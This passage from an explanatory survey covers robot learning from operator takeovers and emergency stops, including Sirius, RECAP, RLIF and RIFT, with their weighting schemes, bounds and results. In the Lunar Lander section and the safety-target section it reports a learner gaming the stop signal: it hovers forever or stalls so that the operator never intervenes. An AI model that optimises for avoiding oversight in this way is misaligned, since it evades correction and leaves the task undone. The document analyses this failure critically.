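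The weighting may have differed too. Li and colleagues' new method draws batches in proportion to the size of each dataset. If their version of intervention-weighted regression did the same, it was closer to the unweighted variant from 2020, which did no better than HG-DAgger. On the tomato robot, the corrections would then have received about 15% of the weight instead of half. The results are strong evidence against copying everything a learner has ever done, but weaker evidence about the equal split.

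Some current systems still weight steps by takeover but copy much less of the learner's own behaviour. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning competition entry for robots that fold clothes. It treats the operator's corrections as better than the learner's usual actions and gives a low weight to the learner's steps far from any takeover, on the grounds that the learner is mostly doing fine there and has little to gain from them. In the 2020 method, those steps served to keep the learner close to its existing behaviour.

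## Weighting the moments before and after a takeover

Intervention-weighted regression gives every learner step the same weight, so the learner copies the drift before a takeover as faithfully as its ordinary driving. It is one case of weighted behavioural cloning, which allows a separate weight for each state-action pair. Training looks for the θ that maximises

the average over (s, a) in D of w(s, a) · log π_θ(a|s).

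Plain cloning sets all the weights to 1, while HG-DAgger gives the operator's actions a weight of 1 and the learner's a weight of 0. Negative weights don't work, because the optimiser could raise the objective without limit by making the negatively weighted actions less and less likely. Weighted cloning can therefore ignore the 15 drifting steps in the example record but can't penalise them.

### Weights from a reward

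Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, take the weights from a reward. Their algorithm repeats four operations:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to a buffer of earlier ones.
2. Fit a value function V(s), which predicts the return from state s, to the returns in the buffer.
3. Compute the advantage of each recorded action, A(s,a) = R − V(s), where R is the return that followed it.
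4. Clone the buffer with the weights w(s,a) = exp(A(s,a)/β).

The constant β controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. Suppose the reward is −1 per step until the task is finished, and β = 5. If the task ends five steps sooner than V predicted, the action has an advantage of 5 and a weight of 2.7. If the task ends when V predicted, the weight is 1, and if it ends five steps later, the weight is 0.37.

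The exponential comes from a constrained optimisation problem. Let μ be the policy that produced the data. The problem is to find the policy that improves most on μ while its average KL divergence from μ stays below a fixed limit. The solution is

π*(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β),

where β acts as the price of moving away from μ. Cloning the data with exponential weights fits a network to this solution. The derivation of intervention-weighted regression also favours staying close to the data, but it leaves the weight w open. Here the reward determines every weight once an engineer has chosen β. In practice the algorithm also caps the weights, because a few very large ones can make training unstable.

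Weights based on takeovers need neither a reward nor a value function. Liu and colleagues argue that this matters because value functions are hard to learn from supervised runs, where the operator rescues every failing attempt and the data therefore contain only successes. In the example record, if the drive ends at step 100, 54 steps remain at step 46 and 40 remain at step 60. The drift brought the car 14 steps closer to the end, exactly as ordinary driving would have. A value function trained only on such drives is unlikely to rate the drift as poor, whereas the takeover at step 61 shows that something was wrong.

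### Four classes of data in Sirius

Liu and colleagues built their weighting scheme into a system called Sirius. A robot does its job while an operator watches and intervenes, and a second process retrains the policy in parallel. The scheme sorts all recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, pre-intervention steps and the learner's other steps. It then sets the share of the training weight that each class receives:

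- Interventions receive half.
- Pre-intervention steps receive nothing.
- Demonstrations keep the share they have in the data.
- The learner's other steps receive whatever is left.

A step's weight is its class's target share of the data divided by that class's actual share. The dataset from the previous section has 9,000 demonstration steps, 24,000 learner steps and 9,000 intervention steps, and here we assume that 3,000 of the learner steps came just before a takeover.

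| Class | Steps | Share in plain cloning | Share in intervention-weighted regression | Share in Sirius | Weight per step in Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 9,000 | 21% | 14% | 21% | 1 |
| Learner, ordinary | 21,000 | 50% | 32% | 29% | 0.57 |
| Learner, pre-intervention | 3,000 | 7% | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Interventions | 9,000 | 21% | 50% | 50% | 2.33 |

Demonstrations keep their share because they are especially useful in the early rounds, when the learner's own data are poor. However, this weighting works only while demonstrations make up less than half of the data. Above that, the shares add up to more than one even if the learner's ordinary steps get none. This could happen in a first round with many demonstrations and few robot runs.

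Liu and colleagues made the pre-intervention window 15 steps long because they observed that their operator took about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions, to react. Expert Intervention Learning also used a 15-step window, but that number came from the car's planning horizon, so the match is a coincidence.

The 100-step example record contains no demonstrations, so Sirius gives half the weight to the 20 operator steps and half to the 65 steps of ordinary driving. The 15 drifting steps, which had 9% of the weight in intervention-weighted regression, get none. The learner has no example of what to do in steps 46 to 60, so its behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from the driving before the drift and the recovery after it.

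### Tests of the class weights

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks with a robot arm that learned from camera images. One simulated task was to fit a square nut over a column, and the other was to insert a hook into a very small hole and hang a wrench on it. The two tasks on real hardware were to put two gears on their shafts and to pack a coffee pod into a drawer. Training began with 30 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task. Three rounds of interventions followed, on the same schedule Mandlekar and colleagues used in their tests.

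Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks after the third round. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. The hardware figure comes from one training run per method, tested in 32 trials.

Intervention-weighted regression, the main baseline, collected its own data. A better policy in one round also produces better data for the next, so the final gap between it and Sirius reflects both the weighting and the data. The other two baselines trained on the data from Sirius. Plain cloning with the same network did poorly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the bad steps it copied. Implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, also did poorly, even with rewards that mirrored the takeover labels.

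The ablations are a cleaner test because every version trained on the same first-round data from the two simulated tasks. Liu and colleagues removed one adjustment at a time:

- In one version, demonstrations lost their protected share.
- In another, interventions got no extra weight.
- In the third, pre-intervention steps counted as ordinary learner steps.

Each change lowered the success rate. Ignoring the steps before a takeover therefore helped on its own, at least on these two tasks. A single operator supervised each task, and the right window length depends on how quickly that person reacts.

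### Keeping 15% of the data

A robot in daily use may produce more data than its owner wants to store or train on. By the third round, the nut task had accumulated more than 3,000 trajectories and the hook task more than 1,600. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 trajectories, about 15% and 30% of these totals, and compared five rules for what to delete: the oldest trajectories, the newest, random ones, those with the most interventions, and those with the fewest.

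Deleting the trajectories with the fewest interventions was the only rule that matched the results from the full dataset, and it sometimes did better. Training also reached a 90% success rate in half as many passes through the data. This rule keeps the most operator steps, and Liu and colleagues add that trajectories with many interventions cover a wider range of situations.

The result qualifies the argument that a learner has to copy its own behaviour to keep its skills. The deleted trajectories were the smoothest, in which the learner acted without help. The learner apparently needed only a modest number of unassisted steps, and the trajectories with interventions still contained some.

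### The same rule in a pretrained policy

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, applied the half-weight rule from Sirius to a vision-language-action model that controls an arm and a five-fingered hand. They discard more data than Liu and colleagues do. If an attempt includes interventions, they keep only the part from the start of the last intervention to the end of the task, which is steps 61 to 100 in the example record. They argue that the model's actions before a takeover are poor, and that attempts with several interventions mix incompatible actions. But if the operator intervenes three times in one attempt, this rule discards the first two interventions along with the model's mistakes.

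The model started from offline demonstrations, and each of three rounds added ten trajectories per task. One control used interventions without the extra weight, and another used the same number of additional demonstrations.

| Training data | Pulling out a tissue | Lifting a plush toy |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions with half the weight | 19/20 | 13/20 |
| Interventions without extra weight | 16/20 | 4/20 |
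| Additional demonstrations | 15/20 | 7/20 |

The toy result suggests that the weighting matters a good deal, because without it interventions did no better than demonstrations. The three-trial difference on the tissue task could easily be chance. By the third round, the interventions had taken 13 minutes of human time, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, because each one lasted about 3 seconds instead of 10.

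### The first moments after a takeover

Sirius gives the operator's first steps after a takeover the same high weight as the rest of the intervention, even though they can be hesitant or abrupt.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the October 2026 study with up to 96 robots, Yu and colleagues use two filters in their version of HG-DAgger. The first filter drops these early steps. If it dropped three steps, no training example from the record's intervention could start before step 64.

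The second filter works during training. Yu and colleagues noticed that about 5 to 10% of the samples had an unusually high loss, meaning that the learner's prediction was far from the operator's action. In each batch, the filter therefore excludes samples with a loss above a cutoff. The cutoff is the larger of a chosen percentile of the batch's losses and a fixed minimum, so the filter removes nothing when all losses are small. An excluded sample stays in the dataset and can count in a later batch.

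A high loss may come from a clumsy jerk of the controls or from the correction the learner most needs, since the learner and the operator also disagree most there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a high loss doesn't prove the operator wrong. Han and colleagues saw their model's loss jump whenever new corrections arrived, and took this as a sign that the corrections were informative. The ablations in the 96-robot study concern a different method, so it is unclear how much either filter helped.

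### Labels instead of weights

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, took another approach to mixed data. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. They decided against advantage-weighted regression because its weights discard or nearly discard much of the data. Their algorithm, RECAP, keeps all of it and attaches a label to each action:

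1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an operator who can intervene, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative".
4. The policy clones every action, with the label as an additional input.

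When the robot works by itself, the system always gives the policy the positive label, and the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training. The drifting steps in the example record can therefore be useful if they are labeled negative, because the policy learns what drifting looks like without reproducing it under the positive label. The label is negative if similar drifts ended in failure elsewhere in the data, since the value function then falls during steps 46 to 60. But if operators rescued every such drift, the value function has the same problem as in Sirius, and some of the drift may get a positive label.

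RECAP always gives the operator's corrections the positive label, whatever the value function predicts, so a slow, hesitant correction gets the same label as a good one. Amin and colleagues call this rule reasonable if experts always correct well. But they also write that a takeover disrupts the task, and that even experts can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality or improve subtle things such as speed. They expect the corrections to fix large mistakes and the robot's autonomous attempts to refine the rest. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, keeps the rule.

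For box assembly, each of two rounds of training used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but was double the original figure after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts, without corrections, raised hourly output by 50%. In a third test, which set a strict standard for how a shirt's collar had to lie, the policy reached 97% success, again without corrections.

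The gains therefore don't depend on interventions, and the box experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the autonomous attempts. Given the same data as RECAP, advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but folded laundry much more slowly. That comparison used the simpler laundry task, so it doesn't show which method makes better use of corrections.

### The same corrections, different training methods

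Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *SimPT*. They simulated seven tasks for two-armed robots and replaced the operator with software. After a failed attempt, the simulator restores a saved moment from a late stage of the task, and a motion planner tries to finish from there. If the planner fails, it tries again from an earlier stage. All the methods started from the same policy, cloned from 50 demonstrations per task, and learned from the same recordings.

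| Training method | Average success in 1,400 trials |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 67.3% |
| HG-DAgger | 82.1% |
| RECAP | 76.5% |
| RECAP with steadier value predictions | 79.4% |

HG-DAgger, the simplest method, also did best on five of the seven tasks. Two other methods learned from pairs of failed and corrected continuations, and reached 71.9% and 63.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that RECAP's value function overfits when data are limited, and that its predictions fluctuate over time, which makes the labels unreliable. They therefore predicted each trajectory's values with a model that had not trained on it, and smoothed the predictions over time. This closed about half the gap to HG-DAgger. On a real robot that plugged in Ethernet cables, with corrections from a human operator, the same changes raised RECAP's success from 18 to 24 of 25 scenarios.

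The simulation favours a method that copies corrections without assessing their quality, because the planner doesn't hesitate or jerk the controls and the dataset includes only its successful recoveries. A human operator's corrections would contain more faults that a value function could detect, but RECAP would still label them all as positive.

Yu and colleagues compared RECAP with HG-DAgger on real robots and human corrections. They also tested their own method, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT), which takes its weights from failures instead of takeovers. Operators no longer correct the robots; they only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. After a failure, FERT works as follows:

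1. It takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped.
2. It searches the successful attempts of all the robots for the ten segments with the most similar images and joint positions.
3. It raises the sampling priority of these segments, plus about a second on either side.
4. The learner clones the successful attempts in proportion to their priorities, which fade unless new failures renew them.

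This is weighted behavioural cloning in which every action the learner copies comes from its own successes. The table shows success rates over 120 trials per task. For comparison, it also shows how often six human operators completed the same tasks by remote control.

| Task | Human operators | HG-DAgger | RECAP | FERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 90.8% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 82.5% | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
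| Charging a phone | 71.7% | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 83.3% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 75.0% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.7% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 97.3% |

On average, HG-DAgger performed almost exactly as well as the people it copied. That may be partly luck, since the match is much looser on individual tasks. FERT did much better than both, but the comparison isn't equal. FERT and RECAP both started from the HG-DAgger policy. FERT then trained for another seven to eight hours with 16 to 96 robots, while RECAP got only one round of improvement, although Amin and colleagues had used several.

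However, more corrections might not have closed the gap. HG-DAgger's success rate at charging a phone was 59.2% with both four and eight robots. On the stool task, its success rate fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16. Yu and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots well.

With 16 robots packing phones, FERT reached 86.7%. In an ablation where the learner sampled its successful attempts uniformly, without priorities from failures, it reached only 64.2%, below the 79.2% it had started with. A learner can therefore get worse by copying its own successful steps indiscriminately. The training data at this stage included no demonstrations or interventions, and including them might have prevented the decline.

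The best way to use quality information may also depend on the model. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares quality labels, weights and filtering on three vision-language-action models, using pretraining data unrelated to takeovers. Labels worked best for one model, and labels and weights worked about equally well for another. For the third, filtering beat labels in all four settings.

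The schemes agree that the operator's steps are worth copying, and differ mostly in how they use the learner's.

| Method | Demonstrations | Learner's ordinary steps | Steps before a takeover | Operator's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | copies | discards | discards | copies |
| HG-DAgger with 96-robot study's filters | uses for the first policy only | discards | discards | copies, minus the first moments and high-loss samples |
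| Intervention-weighted regression | copies, at reduced weight | copies, at reduced weight | copies, at reduced weight | half the total weight |
| Sirius | copies, at their natural share | copies, with the remaining weight | ignores | half the total weight |
| DexHiL | copies | keeps only those after the last takeover | discards | half the total weight, last intervention only |
| RECAP | labels positive at first, later by advantage | labels by advantage | labels by advantage | always labels positive |

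## Learning from the stop signal alone

Most of the weighting schemes above train the learner to copy the operator's corrections, but an emergency stop supplies none. The log shows only that the learner should not have got into the situation that made the operator press the button. Pressing a button takes less skill than steering out of a skid, so more people could supervise a machine this way. It is less clear how much of a task a learner can work out from stops alone.

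### Red buttons with and without a task reward

*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses "large red buttons" to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the learner already has a reward for the task. A stop ends the attempt with no further reward, so the learner spends no time exploring beyond that point. If the operator stops the learner only in states that an expert never visits, the best remaining policy does at least as well as the expert. Mistaken stops weaken this guarantee only slightly if they are rare. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point, the task lasts 100 steps, and the operator wrongly forbids a state that the expert passes through in 2% of attempts. The best remaining policy is then at most 100 × 0.02 = 2 points worse than the expert.

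Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) removed the task reward in *LaND*, arguing that a robot that learns to avoid being switched out of autonomous mode will do its task. Their wheeled robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control, taking over when the robot hit something or strayed into the street or a driveway. A neural network learned to predict, from a camera image and a series of planned heading changes, how likely a takeover was at each coming step. The robot then chose the series with the lowest total predicted likelihood of a takeover. The training data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 takeovers, or about one every nine metres. The robot drove better than those trained by behavioural cloning and by an earlier reinforcement learning method.

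The sidewalk task suits this approach because the robot chose only its heading and could not avoid takeovers by standing still. At a junction, it would have needed an instruction to turn or go straight, since the stops don't show where it should go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback because they are infrequent and suggest no alternative action.

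### RLIF

*RLIF* (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turns takeovers into a reward for standard reinforcement learning. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The learner never receives a reward for the task itself.

One reason to learn from the stop signal instead of copying the expert's corrections is that corrections can be bad examples. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a learner that copies the correction learns to brake too late. With RLIF, the learner should instead learn to avoid the situations that lead to emergency braking.

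In the 100-step example record, step 60 gets a reward of −1 and the other 99 steps get 0. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps through the action value. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty lowers the return from step 46, where the drift begins, by 0.99¹⁴ = 0.87. It also lowers the return from step 1 by 0.55, although the driving there was fine. Correcting this takes data from other drives, in which ordinary driving usually continues without a takeover. RLIF therefore needs no pre-intervention window, but it needs enough drives to separate the drift from the driving before it.

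RLIF can use more than the stop signal. If the operator steers for a while after a takeover, RLIF adds those steps to the training data with a reward of 0, the highest reward available.

### What the RLIF bound covers

Luo and colleagues separate the operator's skill from the operator's judgement. The operator acts according to a policy π_exp, but judges the learner by the action values Q_ref of a reference policy π_ref, which may be much better. The operator takes over with a high probability β, such as 0.95, when

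Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Here δ is the intervention threshold, the amount by which the learner's action may fall short of the operator's.

Let V(π) be the expected task return of a policy and V* the best possible return. Luo and colleagues prove that a policy π̃ that collects the most takeover reward satisfies

V* − V(π̃) ≤ min{V* − V(π_ref), V* − V(π_exp)} + δε/(1 − γ).

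The number ε is the share of the learner's states in which it acts differently from the reference policy or from the operator, whichever share is larger.

For example, suppose the reward is at most 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, so no policy's return can exceed 100 points. Suppose also that the reference policy is 5 points below the best possible return and the operator is 20 points below it. If δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the last term is 10, and the learner is at most 5 + 10 = 15 points below the best possible return.

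The paper gives DAgger a weaker bound, which contains only the operator's shortfall and would be 20 + 10 = 30 points here. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the comparison doesn't establish this. In their proof for DAgger, they also analyse a learner that maximises the takeover reward, with the operator's own policy as the standard of judgement, rather than a learner that copies actions.

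The theorem also assumes that neither the operator's policy nor the reference policy would give the operator a reason to step in. This limits how unskilled the operator can be. If each of the operator's actions is at most δ worse than the reference action, the operator's total return is at most δ/(1 − γ) worse, or 20 points in the example. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the operator judges every state by the same threshold, so a learner that avoids takeovers must act almost as well as the reference policy everywhere. Real operators may watch some parts of a task much more closely than others.

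### How RLIF performed

In simulation, Luo and colleagues used programs of varying skill as operators. The tasks were to turn a pen with a robotic hand and to make two robots, a walker and a hopper, move forward. The scores below are success rates for the pen task. For the other tasks, they are on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Task and operator's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
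|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker, about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

RLIF learned to walk and hop well from operators who could barely do either, whereas HG-DAgger was limited by the actions it copied.

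However, the hopper results suggest that RLIF had sources of information other than takeovers. With random takeovers, whose timing carries no information about the learner's mistakes, RLIF still averaged 90.9 across three operators, compared with 64.8 for behavioural cloning. The initial data probably helped. Luo and colleagues started the hopper with 50 trajectories from an expert dataset and gave every step in them a reward of 0, the highest available, so the learner had examples of good hopping labelled with the best reward. HG-DAgger trained on the same trajectories first, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but it doesn't show what a learner can achieve from stops alone.

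RLIF's performance depended heavily on the operator's judgement. For the walker with the least skilled operator, its score fell from 102.9 to 66.8 when the operator judged by a mediocre standard, and to 33.6 with a poor one.

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator, who took control by touching a 3D mouse. Training began with five imperfect demonstrations. In six rounds, which took 20 minutes, the arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials. These attempts lasted at most five seconds. The operator stepped in whenever the arm seemed to be doing poorly, a much stricter standard than preventing accidents.

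In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a new method on four simulated robot tasks and two real ones, and report a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's. They argue that RLIF treats every takeover as a precise judgment of the learner, although people's timing is inconsistent, so their method estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. Their learner also gets a reward of 10 for completing the task and, on real robots, loses 0.05 for each ordinary step, which penalizes delay.

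### The geometry of avoiding takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues explain when avoiding takeovers is enough to learn a task. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure d(s,a), the share of time that it spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s,a) is the probability that the operator presses the button after action a in state s, the policy's takeover rate is

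I(d) = the sum over all s and a of φ(s,a) · d(s,a).

The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a cube. The takeover rate is linear in the occupancy measure d, so the points where it is lowest form a face of the polytope. This face can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or, if every policy has the same takeover rate, the entire shape.

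In the simplest case, a car is always in the same state and can go left, straight or right. Its possible occupancy measures form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always takes one action, and all other points are mixtures. If the operator stops the car only when it goes left, the takeover rate is the share of time spent going left, which is zero along the edge between "always straight" and "always right". If the operator also stops the car when it goes right, the takeover rate is zero only at the "always straight" corner.

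Informativeness is how much one can infer about performance from the lack of takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in task return between any two policies on the face. A small difference means the stops are informative. If going straight earns 1 point per step and turning earns nothing, the difference is 1 when the operator stops only left turns and 0 when the operator also stops right turns.

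The contrast becomes larger in longer tasks. Suppose a task has ten states with three actions in each, and one action in each state is optimal. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose one action per state. If the operator stops every non-optimal action and the learner can reach all ten states, only one of these remains. At least 39,366, or two thirds, remain if the operator stops only one bad action in one state, and most of these do the task badly.

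Besides the actions the operator stops, the face excludes actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to a state from which a takeover is unavoidable, like speeding up on the way to an icy bend. If some policy can avoid takeovers altogether, a policy with the lowest takeover rate avoids these actions too. But the remaining policies can't be ranked from the stops alone. Pronovost and colleagues prove that any rule for choosing among them picks a suboptimal policy for some task. In the triangle, a rule that chooses "always straight" is wrong if the car's task is to turn right.

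The mathematics in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A stop constrains the possible rewards only through what happens on the stopped trajectory, whereas comparing two trajectories can also give information about states the stopped one never reached.

### The lander that would not land

Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate the problem in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing area. In one version, the program acting as the operator pressed the stop button only if the craft was near the ground and descending too fast. The rule is sensible for safety, and a craft that lands gently never triggers it.

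A craft that stays away from the ground never triggers the stop signal, and RLIF learned to do this. Hovering until time runs out has the same takeover reward as a perfect landing. The reinforcement learning algorithm then favours hovering because it adds a bonus for varied actions, and a craft can vary its actions freely high above the ground, while many actions close to the ground risk a stop. Training runs with the same rule produced quite different policies, as expected when so many policies avoid stops equally well.

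A less extreme case occurred with Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The RLIF learner bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over when a robot stalls. Some operators would therefore take over from a hovering lander, which would penalise hovering as well as crashing. An operator told only to prevent accidents has no reason to take over when the lander hovers.

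### RIFT

Since the stops leave many policies open, something else has to choose among them. Pronovost and colleagues use the prior policy π₀, which the learner had before anyone supervised it, for example from behavioural cloning. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises takeovers and also penalises moving away from π₀. It looks for the policy π that maximises the discounted sum over time of

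−φ(s,a) − ω · KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s)),

where ω is the weight of the second penalty, the KL divergence from the prior.

On average, the divergence penalty equals a reward of ω log π₀(a|s) plus a bonus for varied actions. As ω approaches zero, the learner first rules out every policy with avoidable takeovers, then chooses among the rest using log π₀ as its reward. RLIF has only the bonus for varied actions when choosing among these remaining policies, so its reward there is effectively zero.

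Suppose the car with three actions has a prior of 60% left, 30% straight and 10% right, and the operator stops it whenever it goes left.

| Policy | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| RIFT, ω = 0.5 | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| RIFT, ω near zero | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| RLIF | 0% | 50% | 50% |

RIFT and RLIF both stop going left. RIFT keeps the prior's 3 to 1 preference for going straight, while RLIF treats the two remaining actions as equally good.

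In practice, RIFT repeats three operations:

1. Run the learner until the operator presses the button or the attempt ends.
2. Give the stopped step a reward of −1 and all other steps 0.
3. Update the policy by residual Q-learning on the collected steps.

Residual Q-learning, which *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) also describes, adapts a policy to an added reward without knowing the original policy's reward. A policy cloned from demonstrations is therefore enough to start from.

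A stop ends the attempt. When Pronovost and colleagues told the algorithm that no further reward would follow, the learner put avoiding stops above everything else and its success rate collapsed, even with the takeover penalty set to zero. Losing all future reward was a much larger penalty than they had intended. They therefore let the algorithm estimate the return from the next state as if the attempt had continued.

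### What the improvement lemma proves

Pronovost and colleagues prove that optimising the RIFT objective produces a policy with a lower takeover rate than the prior, unless the prior's rate is already as low as possible. The prior has no divergence penalty, so its total penalty comes only from takeovers. The new policy's total penalty is no higher, and part of it comes from divergence, so its takeover penalty must be lower. In the example with ω = 0.5, the takeover rate falls from 60% to 17%. RLIF has no such guarantee, and a large bonus for varied actions can raise its takeover rate above the prior's.

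The lemma is about takeovers, not the task, so a policy that just hovers could satisfy it. It also assumes that training finds the exact optimum among all possible policies, but a neural network trained on limited data may not find it.

A separate bound limits the loss on the task. If log π₀ differs from the true reward by at most ε on the actions that remain, the average loss per step is at most 2ε + log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions, log|A| is about 1.1, so the bound is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1, where a policy can lose at most 1 per step. The bound becomes 2ε if the comparison also counts the bonus for varied actions, but it still helps only if the prior's preferences resemble the true reward.

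RIFT has no advantage when the prior contains no information about the task. If the prior chooses all actions equally often, RIFT is identical to RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior on the takeover penalty alone. It landed the spacecraft nearly half the time, but RIFT barely changed that success rate, because the prior's preferences came entirely from the stops.

### Tests with different operators and priors

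The main experiments used Lunar Lander, Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker. Pronovost and colleagues cloned priors of different quality from demonstrations by an optimal policy. The simulated operator pressed the button when an action's value fell short of the best action's by more than a threshold B. For the lander, they set B to 5, 3 or 1; lower values made the stops more informative. They ran RLIF as the same program with ω = 0, so it lacked the demonstrations with top rewards that Luo and colleagues had supplied.

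RIFT did better than RLIF across environments, thresholds and priors. The difference was largest with a good prior and a tolerant operator, as expected from the geometry. Values of ω across a range of one or two orders of magnitude gave nearly optimal results.

They then broke the theory's assumptions, first by delaying every stop in the lander game by a fixed number of steps. If an attempt ended during the delay, the stop came at the attempt's last step.

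| Delay in steps | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

A late stop penalises an action that may have had nothing to do with the error. RLIF has no other information to learn from, while RIFT still has the prior. Each test used a fixed delay, but a person's reaction time varies.

Missed stops did RIFT little harm. When the operator ignored 99% of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT still landed in 95% of attempts, while RLIF landed in 20%. Missing some stops at random lowers the average penalty for a bad action but still discourages it. False stops were worse because they end the attempt before the rest of it can be observed. When they interrupted about 90% of otherwise successful attempts, RIFT's success rate fell to 91%. At 99%, it fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

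The delay and noise results don't include the prior's own success rate, so it is hard to tell how much of RIFT's 99% came from the stops. There is better evidence that RIFT learns from stops in an experiment where the stop rule forbade the expert's way of descending. Under that rule, RIFT learned to approach the ground more slowly than the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

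All the operators in the RIFT experiments were programs, because Pronovost and colleagues could not have controlled the threshold, delay and noise as precisely with people. Each run also took 2.5 million steps, which would be 69 hours of supervision at the 10 steps per second of Luo and colleagues' robot arm. A human trial would therefore need a much faster version of the method or many recorded stops from earlier use.

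### Few takeovers as a safety target

Developers of autonomous vehicles often measure progress by the average distance driven between takeovers. Kahn and colleagues call this one of the primary metrics for mobile robots, but note that comparisons based on it are contentious. The lander shows what can happen when a learner optimises such a metric. It reached the target by never attempting the part of the task where the operator might step in. A delivery robot could similarly avoid takeovers by waiting at every crossing.

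A low takeover rate doesn't ensure safety. One stop rule for the lander considered only horizontal movement. RIFT learned to avoid triggering it, but still crashed on some attempts because the rule didn't cover hitting the ground. The takeover rate counts only the dangers that the operator watches for and recognises in time. It also falls when the operator becomes more tolerant or less attentive, even if the learner hasn't changed.

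A target of few takeovers is therefore meaningful only if task success and accidents are also measured separately, and if the rule for stepping in stays the same throughout. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* follows part of this advice. It counts an attempt as successful only if the robot finishes without any human help, and separately reports the share of steps under human control. By these measures, the hovering lander would have no takeovers and a success rate of zero.

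## When operators take over and how good their corrections are

In most simulations so far, a program has played the operator and taken over according to a rule the researchers chose. If people follow a different rule, the method that performs best in simulation may not be the best with a human operator. Several recent studies recorded how people supervise robots, so researchers can now compare these rules with human behaviour.

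### What each method assumes

| Method | The operator takes over when | The operator's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | the state leaves the permitted set P | are good enough to copy |
| Expert Intervention Learning | the state-action pair leaves the good-enough region G | are good enough to copy |
| Intervention-weighted regression | the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck | get the robot through the bottleneck |
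| RLIF | the learner's action is worth less than the operator's by more than δ (with high probability) | can be poor |
| MILE | the operator's own action seems much better than the one he or she expects from the learner (with a probability that grows with the gap) | are noisy but usually good |
| Progress-based model | the robot has made too little progress over the last few steps (with a fixed probability) | are often poor |

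The intervention rules in HG-DAgger, Expert Intervention Learning, RLIF and MILE depend only on the current moment, so an operator who follows one of them doesn't consider what the robot did five seconds ago. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that RLIF's rule may not fully represent real people, and give this as a reason for their tests with a human operator.

### MILE and the expected action

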